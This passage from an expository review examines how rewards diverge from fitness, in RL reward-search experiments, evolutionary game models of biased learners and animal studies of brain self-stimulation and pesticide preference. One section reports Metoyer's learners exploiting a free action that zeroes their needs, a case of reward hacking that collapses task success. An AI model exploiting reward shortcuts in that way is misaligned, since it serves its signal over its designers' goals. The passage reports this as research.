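If the candidates include a reward based only on fitness, the optimal reward does at least as well as that one. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does better.

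### Hunger, thirst and a narrow peak

The first experiment takes place in a grid of 6 by 6 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner holds food and another holds water, and their positions vary between lifetimes but stay fixed within each one. The learner moves, eats and drinks for 75,000 steps, using Q-learning with occasional random actions.

A meal relieves hunger for one step, and fitness rises by 1 for every step the learner is not hungry. Drinking does not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty learner cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step, so a learner that stays beside the food soon goes hungry.

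Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The learner is almost always hungry, so the important difference is between the first two rows, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every candidate that did better than the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The penalty helps because it makes drinking improve the reward immediately. Otherwise, the learner benefits from a drink only through later meals, and Q-learning passes that value back one step at a time.

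The small negative rewards probably help too. The learner's values start near zero, so each negative reward makes the actions it has tried seem worse than those it hasn't, which pushes it to explore. Rewards that were positive when the learner was fed and exactly zero otherwise did very poorly.

Maximum fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties around that value did better than ignoring thirst altogether. At larger penalties, learners were free of thirst much more of the time than the best learner was, but they ate too little. They had learned correctly from their reward, which made being free of thirst worth more than the meals they gave up for it.

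A learner can stay by water and never eat if its penalty for thirst is too large. Suppose a round trip between water and food takes 20 steps, includes two meals worth 0.5 each and leaves the learner thirsty for 10 steps. Ignoring discounting and the small hunger penalty, the total reward for the trip is 1 minus ten times the thirst penalty per step, and the reward for staying by the water is zero. At a thirst penalty of 0.04, the trip's reward is 0.6, so the learner goes. At 0.2, it is −1, so the learner stays by the water and its fitness is zero. Both penalties assign water the wrong value, since water contributes nothing to fitness directly, but only the larger one makes staying more rewarding than the trip.

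People also find this balance hard to strike. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports that practitioners have struggled to specify good rewards in the hungry-thirsty world, a test-bed. In its study of 11 people, their success at picking a reward that worked rose by 41% when they had a score measuring how well a reward agreed with an expert's preferences.

Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively, so their experiment shows which rewards selection would favour but not whether evolution would find them. Other simulations include inheritance. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), for example, learners inherit the weights of their rewards, learn from those rewards during life, and die if they run out of energy.

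### A reward for opening boxes

The second experiment in the same paper replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the learner eats it on the step after opening the box. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions that depended on hunger and on the state of the boxes.

In one condition, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing the learner did in that time could raise its fitness. The best reward for this condition gave −0.05 for most hungry states, but only −0.01 when a box was half open, which made opening boxes worthwhile in itself. The learner practised opening them while they were empty and gathered food at nearly its full rate as soon as it appeared.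 A learner with the best fitness-based reward still had to discover, when the food appeared, that opening boxes leads to food.

Someone who watched only the first 10,000 steps would see a hungry animal wasting its time on empty boxes. But some candidates rewarded playing with boxes too strongly. They kept both boxes open more often than the best candidate did, which left less time for eating.

### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

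With unlimited time in a stable world, a Q-learner rewarded only for fitness would eventually learn to behave well. The thirst penalty and the reward for opening boxes help because lifetimes are short. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued more generally that a reward that differs from the designer's goal helps when the learner is limited, and that how it should differ depends on the limitation.

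Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird in a small grid of three corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it is rewarded only for eating worms, it wanders at random whenever the worm is beyond its planning range, because every action looks equally good. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently from its current square, which made it search systematically.

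The added reward made no difference to a bird that could not plan and moved at random. A bird that planned eight or more steps ahead could find its way to any worm, and the reward for worms alone was already optimal. At planning depths in between, the added reward helped, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead would have.

The effect was much larger when the bird could notice the worm only by standing on the same square. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, report that a bird rewarded only for eating caught about 1 worm in 10,000 steps. It got stuck because it planned with a model that kept predicting food where it had once found some. A bird that moved at random caught about 61. With the best reward, which put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing something it had not done recently, the bird caught 409. This reward kept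 the bird moving even though its model was still faulty.

### When the world or the learner changes

A reward that selection has fitted to one learner in one set of worlds may not suit another. Sorg and colleagues tested this in a limited way. In their Dark Room world, the bird could not tell apart two squares in the middle of the grid. When rewarded only for worms, it kept entering and leaving the room by the same side, because its model predicted that it would come out on the other. The best reward penalised places where the model predicted badly, so the bird took the long way round. This raised its catch from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, close to the best possible by that route.

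The same reward was then tested in a world where a giant fan blows the bird away from the worm. The bird earned 0.078 there, compared with 0.081 under a reward chosen for that world and 0.034 under the reward for worms alone. The transfer worked because the unpredictable place was worth avoiding in both worlds. If the only worms were inside the dark room, the same penalty could keep the bird hungry.

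The effect of a change in ability is less clear, because Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward for each planning depth. But the weights from the foraging experiment suggest a problem. If the bird became able to see distant worms and plan a route to them but kept its old reward, it would get 0.147 for eating a worm, about 0.97 for an action it last took 50 steps ago, and about 0.49 for one it took two steps ago. It would often have reason to turn away from a visible worm to do something it hadn't done for a while, and would lose food through the same habit that multiplied its catch when it was nearly blind.

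Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a reward found by search, first on a new task and then with a new action. The programs learned to solve small puzzles with keys and doors. Under the reward, four kinds of event satisfied a need: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. The search selected how strong each need was and how quickly it returned. The top three candidates all scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower when Metoyer retested them, so part of the selected reward's apparent merit was due to the optimizer's curse.

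On a puzzle not used in the search, learners given the selected reward did better than those given either a reward for novelty or only the task's own reward, but they solved it in only 4 of 20 runs. Learners given a hand-designed reward based on events specific to that puzzle solved it in all 20.

Metoyer then returned to one of the original puzzles and added a free action that set all the needs to zero. Average success during training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than for programs with no added reward. Using the action once gave a reward of 0.64, the most that the needs could provide in a whole attempt. After that, picking up the key and opening the door brought no extra reward, because those needs did not return until the next attempt. The action was absent during the search, so the search could not reject rewards that the action could exploit.

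Selection can keep adjusting an animal's rewards as its environment changes, but that environment includes other animals, which are also evolving. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that evolution slowly aligns reward with fitness while changes in the environment push the two apart again.

### The covariance-based law of effect

Borgstede (2021), in *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, gives a formula that shows where the lag between reward and fitness enters. It starts from the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's average behaviour into two parts:

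w̄ Δb̄ = Covᵢ(wᵢ, bᵢ) + Eᵢ(wᵢ Δbᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the time animal i spends on some activity, wᵢ is its fitness, a bar marks a population average and Δ marks a change. The covariance, Cov, is positive when animals that do more of the activity leave more offspring. The last term is the average change within individuals, weighted by their fitness.

Suppose two animals forage for 2 and 4 hours a day and leave 1 and 3 offspring respectively, all of which forage exactly as their parents did. Average foraging time rises from 3 hours to 3.5. Average fitness is 2, so the left side is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The covariance is also 1, and the last term is zero because the offspring do not differ from their parents.

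Borgstede then applies the same split inside a single animal, treating repeated episodes of its behaviour, numbered j, as the population:

wᵢ Δbᵢ = Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ) + Eⱼ(wᵢⱼ Δbᵢⱼ)

A single episode has no fitness of its own, since fitness belongs to a whole life. It does have a measurable result p, such as the amount of food obtained, and across the population this result may predict fitness. If the best straight-line prediction is w = β₀ + βp, Borgstede puts that prediction in place of wᵢⱼ. The constant β₀ has no covariance with anything, so only the slope β remains in front, and everything else goes into a residual δ:

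wᵢ Δbᵢ = β Covⱼ(pᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ) + δ

Under the covariance-based law of effect, an animal changes its behaviour in proportion to how strongly the behaviour brings in the reinforcer, multiplied by how strongly the reinforcer predicts fitness, plus a residual.

Suppose an animal with a fitness of 1 spends 1 hour at a fruit patch on half of its days and gets 10 units of sugar, and spends 3 hours there on the other half and gets 30. The covariance between visit length and sugar is 10. If each unit of sugar adds 0.02 to fitness, then under the law, the average visit lengthens by 0.2 hours, from 2 to 2.2. The extra time brings in 2 more units of sugar and raises fitness by 0.04.

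If the slope changes but the animal's felt reward for sugar stays the same, the animal still lengthens its visits by 0.2 hours per round of learning. It cannot observe the slope, and its sensitivity to sugar evolved to suit the slope its ancestors faced.

| Fitness per unit of sugar | Change due to β × covariance | Actual change | Residual δ | Effect on fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | +0.2 hours | +0.2 hours | 0 | +0.04 |
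| 0 | 0 | +0.2 hours | +0.2 | 0 |
| −0.02 | −0.2 hours | +0.2 hours | +0.4 | −0.04 |

The animal behaves identically in all three rows and still gets the sugar it expects. In the last row, each round of successful learning makes it worse off. Field biologists have found animals in a similar position after people altered their surroundings.

Selection among animals would now work against long visits, but slowly. Each extra hour lowers fitness by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so if visit length has a variance of 1 across animals, its covariance with fitness is −0.2. Even with perfect inheritance and an average fitness of 1, selection would shorten the average visit by only 0.2 hours per generation, and learning could restore that in a single round.

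The equation still balances in the last row because δ accounts for the difference. It would balance for any behaviour, so its empirical content is in Borgstede's further claim that natural selection favours learning mechanisms that follow the covariance between behaviour and predictors of fitness. That claim is plausible where the slope has been stable for many generations. Borgstede allows the slope to differ between contexts, but an animal can respond to the difference only if it can tell the contexts apart.

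### How loosely can reward follow fitness?

The economists Luis Rayo and Arthur Robson draw a stronger conclusion from the idea that utility covers only what an animal fails to understand. They argue that the strength of an evolved preference depends on how ignorant the individual is of the outcome's significance, not on how much the outcome contributes to fitness. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utility fills this gap in understanding but deny that utility and fitness are therefore unrelated.

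Korb and Brumley's logical objection is sound. Suppose one act raises the chance of reproducing by 0.10 and another lowers it by 0.10, and an animal underestimates both effects by half. The true effects then differ from its estimates by +0.05 and −0.05, so the good act needs a pleasure and the bad one a pain to make up the difference. Utility follows fitness whenever the animal underestimates effects in this way. Korb and Brumley also suggest that feelings evolved before prediction did. Feelings would then have had to favour fit acts from the start, because nothing else guided behaviour.

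Korb and Brumley's simulation supports their position less well. It starts with 40 creatures on a 41-by-41 grid. Each creature chooses between two acts using Samuelson and Swinkels' rule, and passes on its utility for one of them with small mutations. They ran three settings 30 times each and found average correlations between utility and fitness of −0.0125, −0.0002 and +0.0120. The first and last differ reliably from zero, which refutes the claim that no association can evolve, but each accounts for less than 0.02% of the variation in fitness.

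The gap is also unlikely to explain the positive result. In that setting, the true chances of reproducing are 0.20 and 0.15, and the creatures estimate them as 0.19 and 0.14. Both estimates are 0.01 too low, so the difference between them, which decides the choice, is the correct 0.05, and there is no gap.

In a second set of runs, utility began to evolve before, after or at the same time as prediction, and it reached higher values when it started early. When creatures underestimated the act and their predictions began to improve only at step 150, the average utility reached 0.84. However, it also reached 0.74 in creatures whose predictions were accurate and never evolved, where utility should be zero according to the theory. The choice depends only on whether the total is above zero, so a creature that already prefers the better act does no worse by liking it far too much, and its utility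 can drift upwards without selection. Because only one act had a utility, the simulation also cannot show whether better acts generally feel better than worse ones.

The rewards that Singh and colleagues found by search bear more directly on the dispute, because they cover several kinds of event at once. The best rewards had sensible signs, favouring eating, relief from thirst and searching for worms, all of which helped the learner. But their sizes did not follow fitness. The foraging bird gained all its fitness from eating, yet its best reward weighted eating less than a sixth as heavily as doing something new.

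## Simulated and theoretical competition between learners: when a wrong payoff is favoured

A solitary learner gains from an inaccurate reward only when the reward compensates for one of the learner's limits, such as a short lifetime or poor foresight. A learner with rivals can also gain from one because the rivals learn too. An animal that overvalues food will fight for food that isn't worth the fight, and its rivals may learn to give way. The food they then leave can more than make up for what the animal lost by fighting.

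Economists study such cases with the indirect evolutionary approach, which goes back to work by Werner Güth in the 1990s. In these models, selection acts on an inherited trait, such as how strongly a learner feels a reward or which beliefs it can hold. The learner does whatever looks best to it, and the true payoffs of its actions determine how fast the trait spreads. An inaccurate trait can benefit the individual that carries it while harming the group.

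### Preferred and beneficial actions

*Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) uses the Hawk-Dove game, a standard biological model of contests over food, in which two animals compete for an item worth V = 2. If both play hawk, they fight. The winner takes the item and the other animal loses C = 4, so each gets −1 on average. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the item and the dove gets nothing. If two doves meet, one gets the item at random, so each gets 1 on average.

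The table gives the average payoff per contest in a group of ten whose members meet at random.

| Hawks in the group | Payoff to a hawk | Payoff to a dove | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

With five hawks, nobody gains by switching alone, even though hawks earn 50% more than doves. A dove that became a hawk would be the sixth, and its payoff would fall from 0.44 to 0.33. If a hawk became a dove, its payoff would fall from 0.67 to 0.56.

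McNamara and colleagues call hawk the preferred action, because it pays more in this settled arrangement, and dove the beneficial action, because the others do better when there are more doves. They prove that the same inequality arises in small groups under two fairly general assumptions. Each action must become relatively less attractive as more of the others take it, and one of the two must benefit the others, or at least never harm them. Their other examples are animals choosing between foraging alone and sharing a common food source, and "scroungers" that eat what "producers" have found.

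### Why an unbiased learner can be exploited

In the simulation, 15,000 individuals lived in separate groups and played many rounds. Each kept a running average of its rewards from each action:

R = (r₀ + total reward from the action) / (1 + number of times it took the action)

The constant r₀ was a small starting credit that encouraged the animal to try both actions early. After that, the animal usually took the action with the higher average, and occasionally the other. The animals could not recognise one another, so none could build a reputation.

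When rewards equalled true payoffs, the rule worked as intended. In groups of ten, close to half of all choices were hawk, and most individuals specialised in one action. Those that mostly played dove earned more from dove than from hawk, given what the rest of their group was doing. But they earned less than those that mostly played hawk, and chance largely determined which action a learner specialised in.

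An animal can improve its odds by overvaluing food. The inflation bias α is the ratio of the reward the animal feels from food to the food's fitness value. The animal still values a lost fight accurately. At α = 1 it is unbiased, and at α = 1.2 a food item worth 2 feels like 2.4.

Suppose an animal with α = 1.2 is one of the doves in a group with five hawks. Playing hawk would earn it 0.33 per contest and playing dove 0.44, but it values these payoffs at 0.62 and 0.53. It therefore plays hawk and loses 0.11 per contest. The group now has six hawks. The original five are unbiased, and each now earns 0.33 but could earn 0.44 by switching to dove. Once one of them learns this and switches, the group is back to five hawks, including the biased animal, which now earns 0.67. The animal that switched earns 0.44.

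When McNamara and colleagues put a single animal with an inflated reward into an otherwise unbiased population, it earned more than the rest. It played hawk more often, and the others in its group learned to play hawk less.

They compare this with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to an action and the other then picks the best reply. The first mover can often do better than if both had chosen at the same time, because it can choose an action that would be a mistake if the other player's choice were fixed but that leads the other player to reply favourably. In the Hawk-Dove groups nobody moves first, but the bias commits its bearer to hawk, and the unbiased learners adjust to it as a second mover would. The biased animal doesn't need to plan this or understand its rivals.

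### How far the bias evolves

McNamara and colleagues then let the bias evolve. An animal's chance of becoming a parent rose with its true payoff, and each offspring inherited the average of its two parents' biases plus a small random deviation. In small groups the average bias rose quickly and settled well above 1.

The example with α = 1.2 shows roughly what happens once every animal has the bias. An animal with bias α prefers hawk while hawks make up less than α/2 of the others in its group, here 60%. A group of ten therefore settles at six hawks. Each hawk faces five other hawks among nine animals (56%) and keeps fighting, while each dove faces six (67%) and keeps yielding. Hawks and doves now earn the same, 0.33, so no animal is exploited any longer, but they all earn less than the average of 0.56 in an unbiased group.

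The simulations gave the same result. After the bias had evolved, hawks no longer had an advantage, and the population's average fitness had fallen. Most animals would have earned slightly more per contest by playing dove than by playing hawk, at least until the others reacted. In the example, a hawk that switched to dove would get 0.44 for a while, but then one of the doves would switch to hawk, and the first animal's payoff would return to 0.33.

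Each increase in bias spread through the population because the individual that had it gained relative to the others. Part of that gain came directly out of the others' payoffs, and the extra fighting caused further losses that everyone shared. This kind of selection cannot take the average payoff into account. The average is highest, at 1, when the group has at most one hawk, because two hawks then never meet.

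The evolved bias shrank as groups got larger, and in groups of 50 it was close to 1. In a group of 50, one additional hawk makes up only 1/49 of the opponents that any other member meets, compared with 1/9 in a group of ten, so a stubborn individual has very little effect on what its rivals learn. It also has less to gain, because the gap between hawks and doves once the group has settled is 0.04 instead of 0.22. An animal that can't influence the others should take the action with the highest current payoff, which requires accurate rewards. McNamara and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias in small groups isn't an artefact of their learning rule.

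The direction of the bias is less certain than its existence. In the producer-scrounger game with groups of three or four, no settled arrangement exists, and the bias fell below 0.75. Selection could also have produced the same fighting in other ways, for example by making an animal overestimate its chance of winning or start life inclined to play hawk. These simulations show that such a bias could evolve, but not that any particular species has it.

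### A game in which accuracy is a fitness minimum

Hawk is the better position, so it is not very surprising that selection favours animals that insist on it. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) looks at games in which neither action is better.

In their simplest example, five players each choose one of two actions, and a player's payoff is the number of others who chose the other action. If everyone chooses at random, the average payoff is 2. Now let one player always choose the second action while the other four learn from accurate rewards. They adjust until both actions pay them equally. If each learner takes the second action with probability p, this requires

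3p + 1 = 3(1 − p)

The left side is what a learner gets from the first action, and the right side is what it gets from the second. The solution is p = 1/3, so on average 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67 of the others choose the opposite action to the committed player. It would have done equally well by always choosing the first action, since only its consistency matters.

In the full model, groups of ten learners foraged on two identical patches, where food per animal fell as a patch got more crowded. The bias is on a different scale here, with zero meaning accurate. A learner with bias α experiences food from one patch as worth e^α times its true value and food from the other as worth e^−α times its true value.

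Selection moves the average bias towards zero. If most of the population leans towards one patch, that patch is crowded, and individuals that lean towards it less do better. But zero is also a local fitness minimum. In a population of accurate learners, an individual with a small bias in either direction does better than the accurate ones, and one with a somewhat larger bias does better still. Once the population becomes accurate, selection therefore starts to split it into learners with opposite biases.

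Whether the population then splits depends on inheritance. McNamara and colleagues simulated both sexual and asexual reproduction in the producer-scrounger game, where the point of attraction was a bias of about 11% in favour of scrounged food. In their model of sexual reproduction, offspring resemble the average of their parents, which keeps the population in a single cluster. Under asexual reproduction, the population split into three types: one overvalued scrounged food, another overvalued food it had found itself, and the third was relatively unbiased and adapted to whatever group it landed in. The third type can survive because insisting on one action is risky when others insist on it too. In the five-player example, four players who all insist on the same action get 1 each, while the lone learner gets 4.

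A population can therefore value its rewards correctly on average even when many of its members do not, and a biologist who measured only the average would miss these individual errors. The effect on the group also differs from Hawk-Dove. In the five-player example, the four learners still get 2 each while the committed player gets an extra 0.67. The group average rises to 2.13 because the players are better spread over the two actions.

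This splitting varied a lot in strength. It was very weak in Hawk-Dove, and it weakened in larger groups for the same reason as the inflation bias did. A second learning rule gave similar results with accurate rewards and a bias in the learner's initial preference instead. Selection in these games therefore favours commitment, and a distorted reward is only one way to produce it.

### Better-fitting models that fail to spread

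Fudenberg and Lanzani apply the same test to wrong beliefs. In their population, each person inherits a model, which is a set of possible beliefs, fits it to the previous generation's data, and acts on the belief that fits best. Models that lead to better actions become more common. These people face no rivals. A few mutants consider a wider range of possibilities than everyone else, so their model fits the data at least as well.

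One example again uses the monopolist with the wrong demand lines, who earns 68 by charging 2 and only 20 by charging 10. Suppose that 35 of every 36 such sellers charge the low price. The best available line predicts sales of 33.3 at that price, and actual sales are 34. Nearly all the data come from the low price, so a mutant that considers a slightly wider range of lines improves its fit mainly by raising its estimate of demand at every price. The high price now looks better to the mutant, so it charges 10. Its better-fitting model dies out because it earns only 20, while the others average about 67.

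If fewer than 97% of the sellers charge the low price, the opposite happens. The data then include more sales at the high price, which fall far short of the forecast of 6.7. The mutant therefore fits a steeper demand line, charges 2, earns 68 and spreads. Whether widening the model succeeds thus depends on what the rest of the population is doing.

A bigger improvement can also fail. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's version of the income-tax example, workers choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5, and income equals effort plus luck. The tax rate on additional income is about 17% up to an income of 5.33 and 92% above it. Workers who believe in a single flat rate choose 5, although 4 would be best. Mutants who allow for a rate that rises with income are closer to the truth, but they learn from people whose incomes lie around the point where the rate jumps. They assume the rate rises that steeply across the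 whole schedule, so they cut their effort to 3 and end up worse off than those who believe in the flat rate.

A mutation can also do badly for its bearers but produce evidence that helps everyone else. Fudenberg and Lanzani give the example of thalidomide, an insomnia treatment that doctors began to prescribe for morning sickness, with terrible harm to unborn children. Evidence from the disaster showed that the drug blocks the growth of blood vessels, which led to its successful use against myeloma, a cancer. Doctors could adopt that use without accepting the idea that had led to the disaster.

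In all these cases the improved model is still wrong. He and Libgober (2020) note in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* that in decisions without rivals, a fully correct model does at least as well in the long run as any wrong one, unless the data are not enough to distinguish the models. When there are rivals, a wrong model can do better than a correct one.

### Wrong models that beat the correct one

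He and Libgober give a simple example in a later version of that work. Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce. For convenient numbers, suppose the price exceeds the cost per unit by 12 minus the firms' total output. If both firms know this, each produces 4 units and earns 4 × 4 = 16.

Now suppose one firm believes each unit lowers the price by only 0.5, when it actually lowers it by 1. The firm adjusts its estimate of overall demand until its price forecasts are right on average, so it does not notice the error. It produces 6 units, because it underestimates how much its own output lowers the price. The correct firm's best reply is 3 units. The margin is then 12 − 9 = 3, so the mistaken firm earns 18 and the correct one 9. A first mover would also choose 6 units in a sequential version of the game.

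| Believed fall in price per unit | Profit against a correct firm | Profit when both firms share the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 11.5 |
| 1 (the truth) | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 18 |

The table shows why the kind of error that spreads depends on which firms meet. If firms meet at random, a few newcomers will mostly face firms that judge the effect of output on price correctly, and underestimating that effect is profitable. If firms meet only their own kind, underestimating it is ruinous and overestimating it is profitable, because both firms produce less and keep the price high. Overestimating then raises the profits of the firms that do it without lowering any rival's.

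In a further result from He and Libgober's 2020 paper, the firms' mistake about price comes from a mistake about how correlated their signals of demand are. Demand now varies from day to day, and each firm gets a private, imperfect signal of it before deciding how much to produce. The two signals are partly correlated. Some firms overestimate the correlation, which He and Libgober call projection bias, and others underestimate it, which is correlation neglect. All firms must learn from experience how sensitive the price is to output.

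Suppose that after a promising signal a firm produces 10 units more than usual, its rival produces 5 more on average, and each extra unit lowers the price by 1 cent. The price then falls by 15 cents. A firm with projection bias thinks its rival saw nearly the same signal and produced, say, 8 units more. It attributes the 15-cent drop to 18 extra units and concludes that each one lowers the price by only 0.83 cents. A firm with correlation neglect might think its rival produced 2 more, and would conclude that each extra unit lowers the price by 1.25 cents.

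The rest follows the same logic as the table. When firms meet at random, a small group with projection bias earns more than firms with correct beliefs, provided the bias is not too large, because the biased firms overproduce and their rivals cut back. When firms meet only others of their own type, those with any degree of correlation neglect earn more than those with correct beliefs.

Both results require the firms to learn the price sensitivity. If they already know it, the false belief has only its direct effect, which works in the opposite direction. A firm that expects its rival to share its good news also expects more competition on good days, so it produces less. Under random matching, a small projection bias then no longer gives an advantage over firms with correct beliefs. He and Libgober (2025) restate the result in *Higher-Order Beliefs and (Mis)learning from Prices*, saying that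 exaggerating the correlation helps firms that infer price sensitivity from prices and harms firms that know it.

Rivals must also be able to tell which group a firm belongs to, though they needn't know what it believes. If they can't, they choose the same output whichever firm they face. A firm with correct beliefs then already makes the best reply to the mixture of firms it meets, so no mistaken firm can do better. The animals in the Hawk-Dove groups didn't need to tell each other apart in this way, because they stayed together long enough for the biased individual's behaviour to shape what the others learned.

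Intermediate matching can give results that neither extreme would suggest. In one of He and Libgober's examples, a certain wrong model cannot displace the correct one when players meet at random or when they meet only their own kind, but it can when between 25% and about 56% of matches are reserved for their own kind. Players with the wrong model do best when they form an optimistic belief from their matches with players who hold the correct model, and then use that belief to cooperate with each other.

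How common a model is can matter just as much. In another example, two investors each put in 1 or 2 units. Each unit returns as much as the total the two have put in, and putting in 2 costs an extra 5.5. Investors with the correct model always put in 1, and each earn 2 when paired together. Others wrongly believe the return is a multiple of the total minus a fixed amount, say 6, and they estimate the multiple from experience.

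When a few investors with the wrong model are among many correct ones, they estimate the multiple at 3, although it is 1 and nothing is subtracted. They put in 2 against partners who put in 1, and earn only 0.5. When nearly everyone holds the wrong model, they mostly meet each other and estimate the multiple at 2.5. At that estimate they still put in 2 with a partner who does the same, and each earns 2.5. They no longer put in 2 with a correct investor, who earns 2. Investors with the wrong model therefore earn less than correct ones when they are rare but more when they are common, even though the model is equally wrong in both cases. When it is common, it also leaves the whole population better off.

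## Laboratory experiments on animals and people

A programmer can set a simulated learner's reward to any number and then count its offspring. Experimenters who work with live animals have cruder tools, such as an electrode in the brain or a drug in the food, but they can still change one thing at a time and so show that a reward or a gap in experience causes a bad choice. They seldom show how much the choice reduces fitness, because most laboratory animals never breed during an experiment and experimenters usually stop before the animals starve. The usual measures are lever presses, food intake and body weight.

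### Electrical reward

The most direct way to separate reward from benefit is to stimulate the brain itself. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts how this method began by accident. James Olds, a psychologist new to brain surgery, aimed an electrode at the midbrain of his first rat but placed it much too far forward. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the part of the table where it had been when he switched on the current. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then tested rats that could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever.

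*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal with and without electrical stimulation of the brain. Without current, a rat pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. When each press gave up to half a second of current at a rewarding site, rats pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times at the best sites.

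Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze to test whether rats would seek out the current or whether it only made them repeat whatever they were doing. Their average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth, so they had learned where the reward was and went to get it. To reach the pedal, rats also crossed a floor that gave them painful shocks, and they endured far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

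Some rats did not tire of the reward. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. The reward seemed to wear off when the electrode was further forward. One such rat pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or 24.

A rat with free access to food can eat when it stops pressing the lever, so these results don't show that the rats harmed themselves. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats a limited daily session in which they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some spent the session on stimulation and ate too little to maintain their weight.

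The rats might have starved themselves because the current suppressed their hunger, or because they preferred the current even while hungry. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, distinguished between these explanations using 16 rats. Each rat went without water for 23½ hours a day and earned its water by pressing a lever in a half-hour session. Once it was pressing steadily, the researchers added a second lever that delivered stimulation. Over the next four days, eight rats almost entirely neglected the water, while the other eight kept drinking. When Rossi and Stutz repeated the test with food, the same eight rats neglected the food too. If the two preferences had been unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would have been about 1 in 13,000.

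Rossi and Stutz recorded the timing of every stimulation, then switched off the stimulation lever and played the recording back, so that each rat received the same pattern of current without pressing for it. The rats ate and drank about as much as they did with no current. So the current had not removed their hunger or thirst, and they neglected food and water only when they had to choose between those and pressing the lever.

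It is less clear why only half the rats did this. The eight that did all had electrodes in or near the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres, and none of the others had one in that tract. The eight had also pressed faster for stimulation before the competition began. Rossi and Stutz acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward's strength from that of the electrode's location.

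The harm also depended on the schedule, because the rats could get water or food only during the session, and half an hour of bad choices left them without supplies for a whole day. The preference itself still fits the definition of a misspecified payoff. The rats received exactly the reward they pressed for, and the self-depriving ones did not go back to food or water after four days of experience.

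### Pesticide in sugar water

A chemical in food might have a similar effect on animals outside the laboratory. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that act on the same type of nerve receptor as nicotine. In *Bees prefer foods containing neonicotinoid pesticides*, Kessler, Tiedeken and colleagues (2015) offered buff-tailed bumblebees and honeybees a choice between plain sugar solution and solution containing one of three neonicotinoids. The bees could not taste any of the three, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Bees Prefer Nectar Containing Pesticides* (2015). According to a plain-language account on TheScienceBreaker, they still preferred low concentrations of imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, although these made them eat less food overall.

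Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking Honeybee Preference for Neonicotinoids by Interfering With Dopamine Signaling*, tested honeybees one at a time with two feeders. A bee visited both equally often but drank for longer at the one with thiamethoxam, a neonicotinoid. Bees can't taste it, so the preference must come from what happens after they swallow it. While bees fed on the laced solution, their brains contained more dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, than those of bees fed on plain sugar, but the difference was gone ten minutes later. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors reduced the preference. This is stronger evidence that dopamine causes the preference than the dopamine measurements alone, though such a drug might also change feeding in other ways.

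In a larger test with five feeders, 600 honeybees took more of the laced solutions from the first day. But they lived in only three cages, and bees in the same cage can influence each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 600 independent bees.

Other experiments have not always found the preference:

- Muth, Gaxiola and Leonard (2020), in *No evidence for neonicotinoid preferences in the bumblebee Bombus impatiens*, found none in a North American species offered imidacloprid.
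- *Sublethal doses of insecticide reduce thermal tolerance of a stingless bee* (2023) reports no preference for imidacloprid in three hives, one of which favoured the clean solution.
- In *Foraging bumblebees acquire a preference for neonicotinoid-treated food with prolonged exposure* (2018), regular foragers at first favoured clean sugar, and the bees shifted to thiamethoxam only with time.

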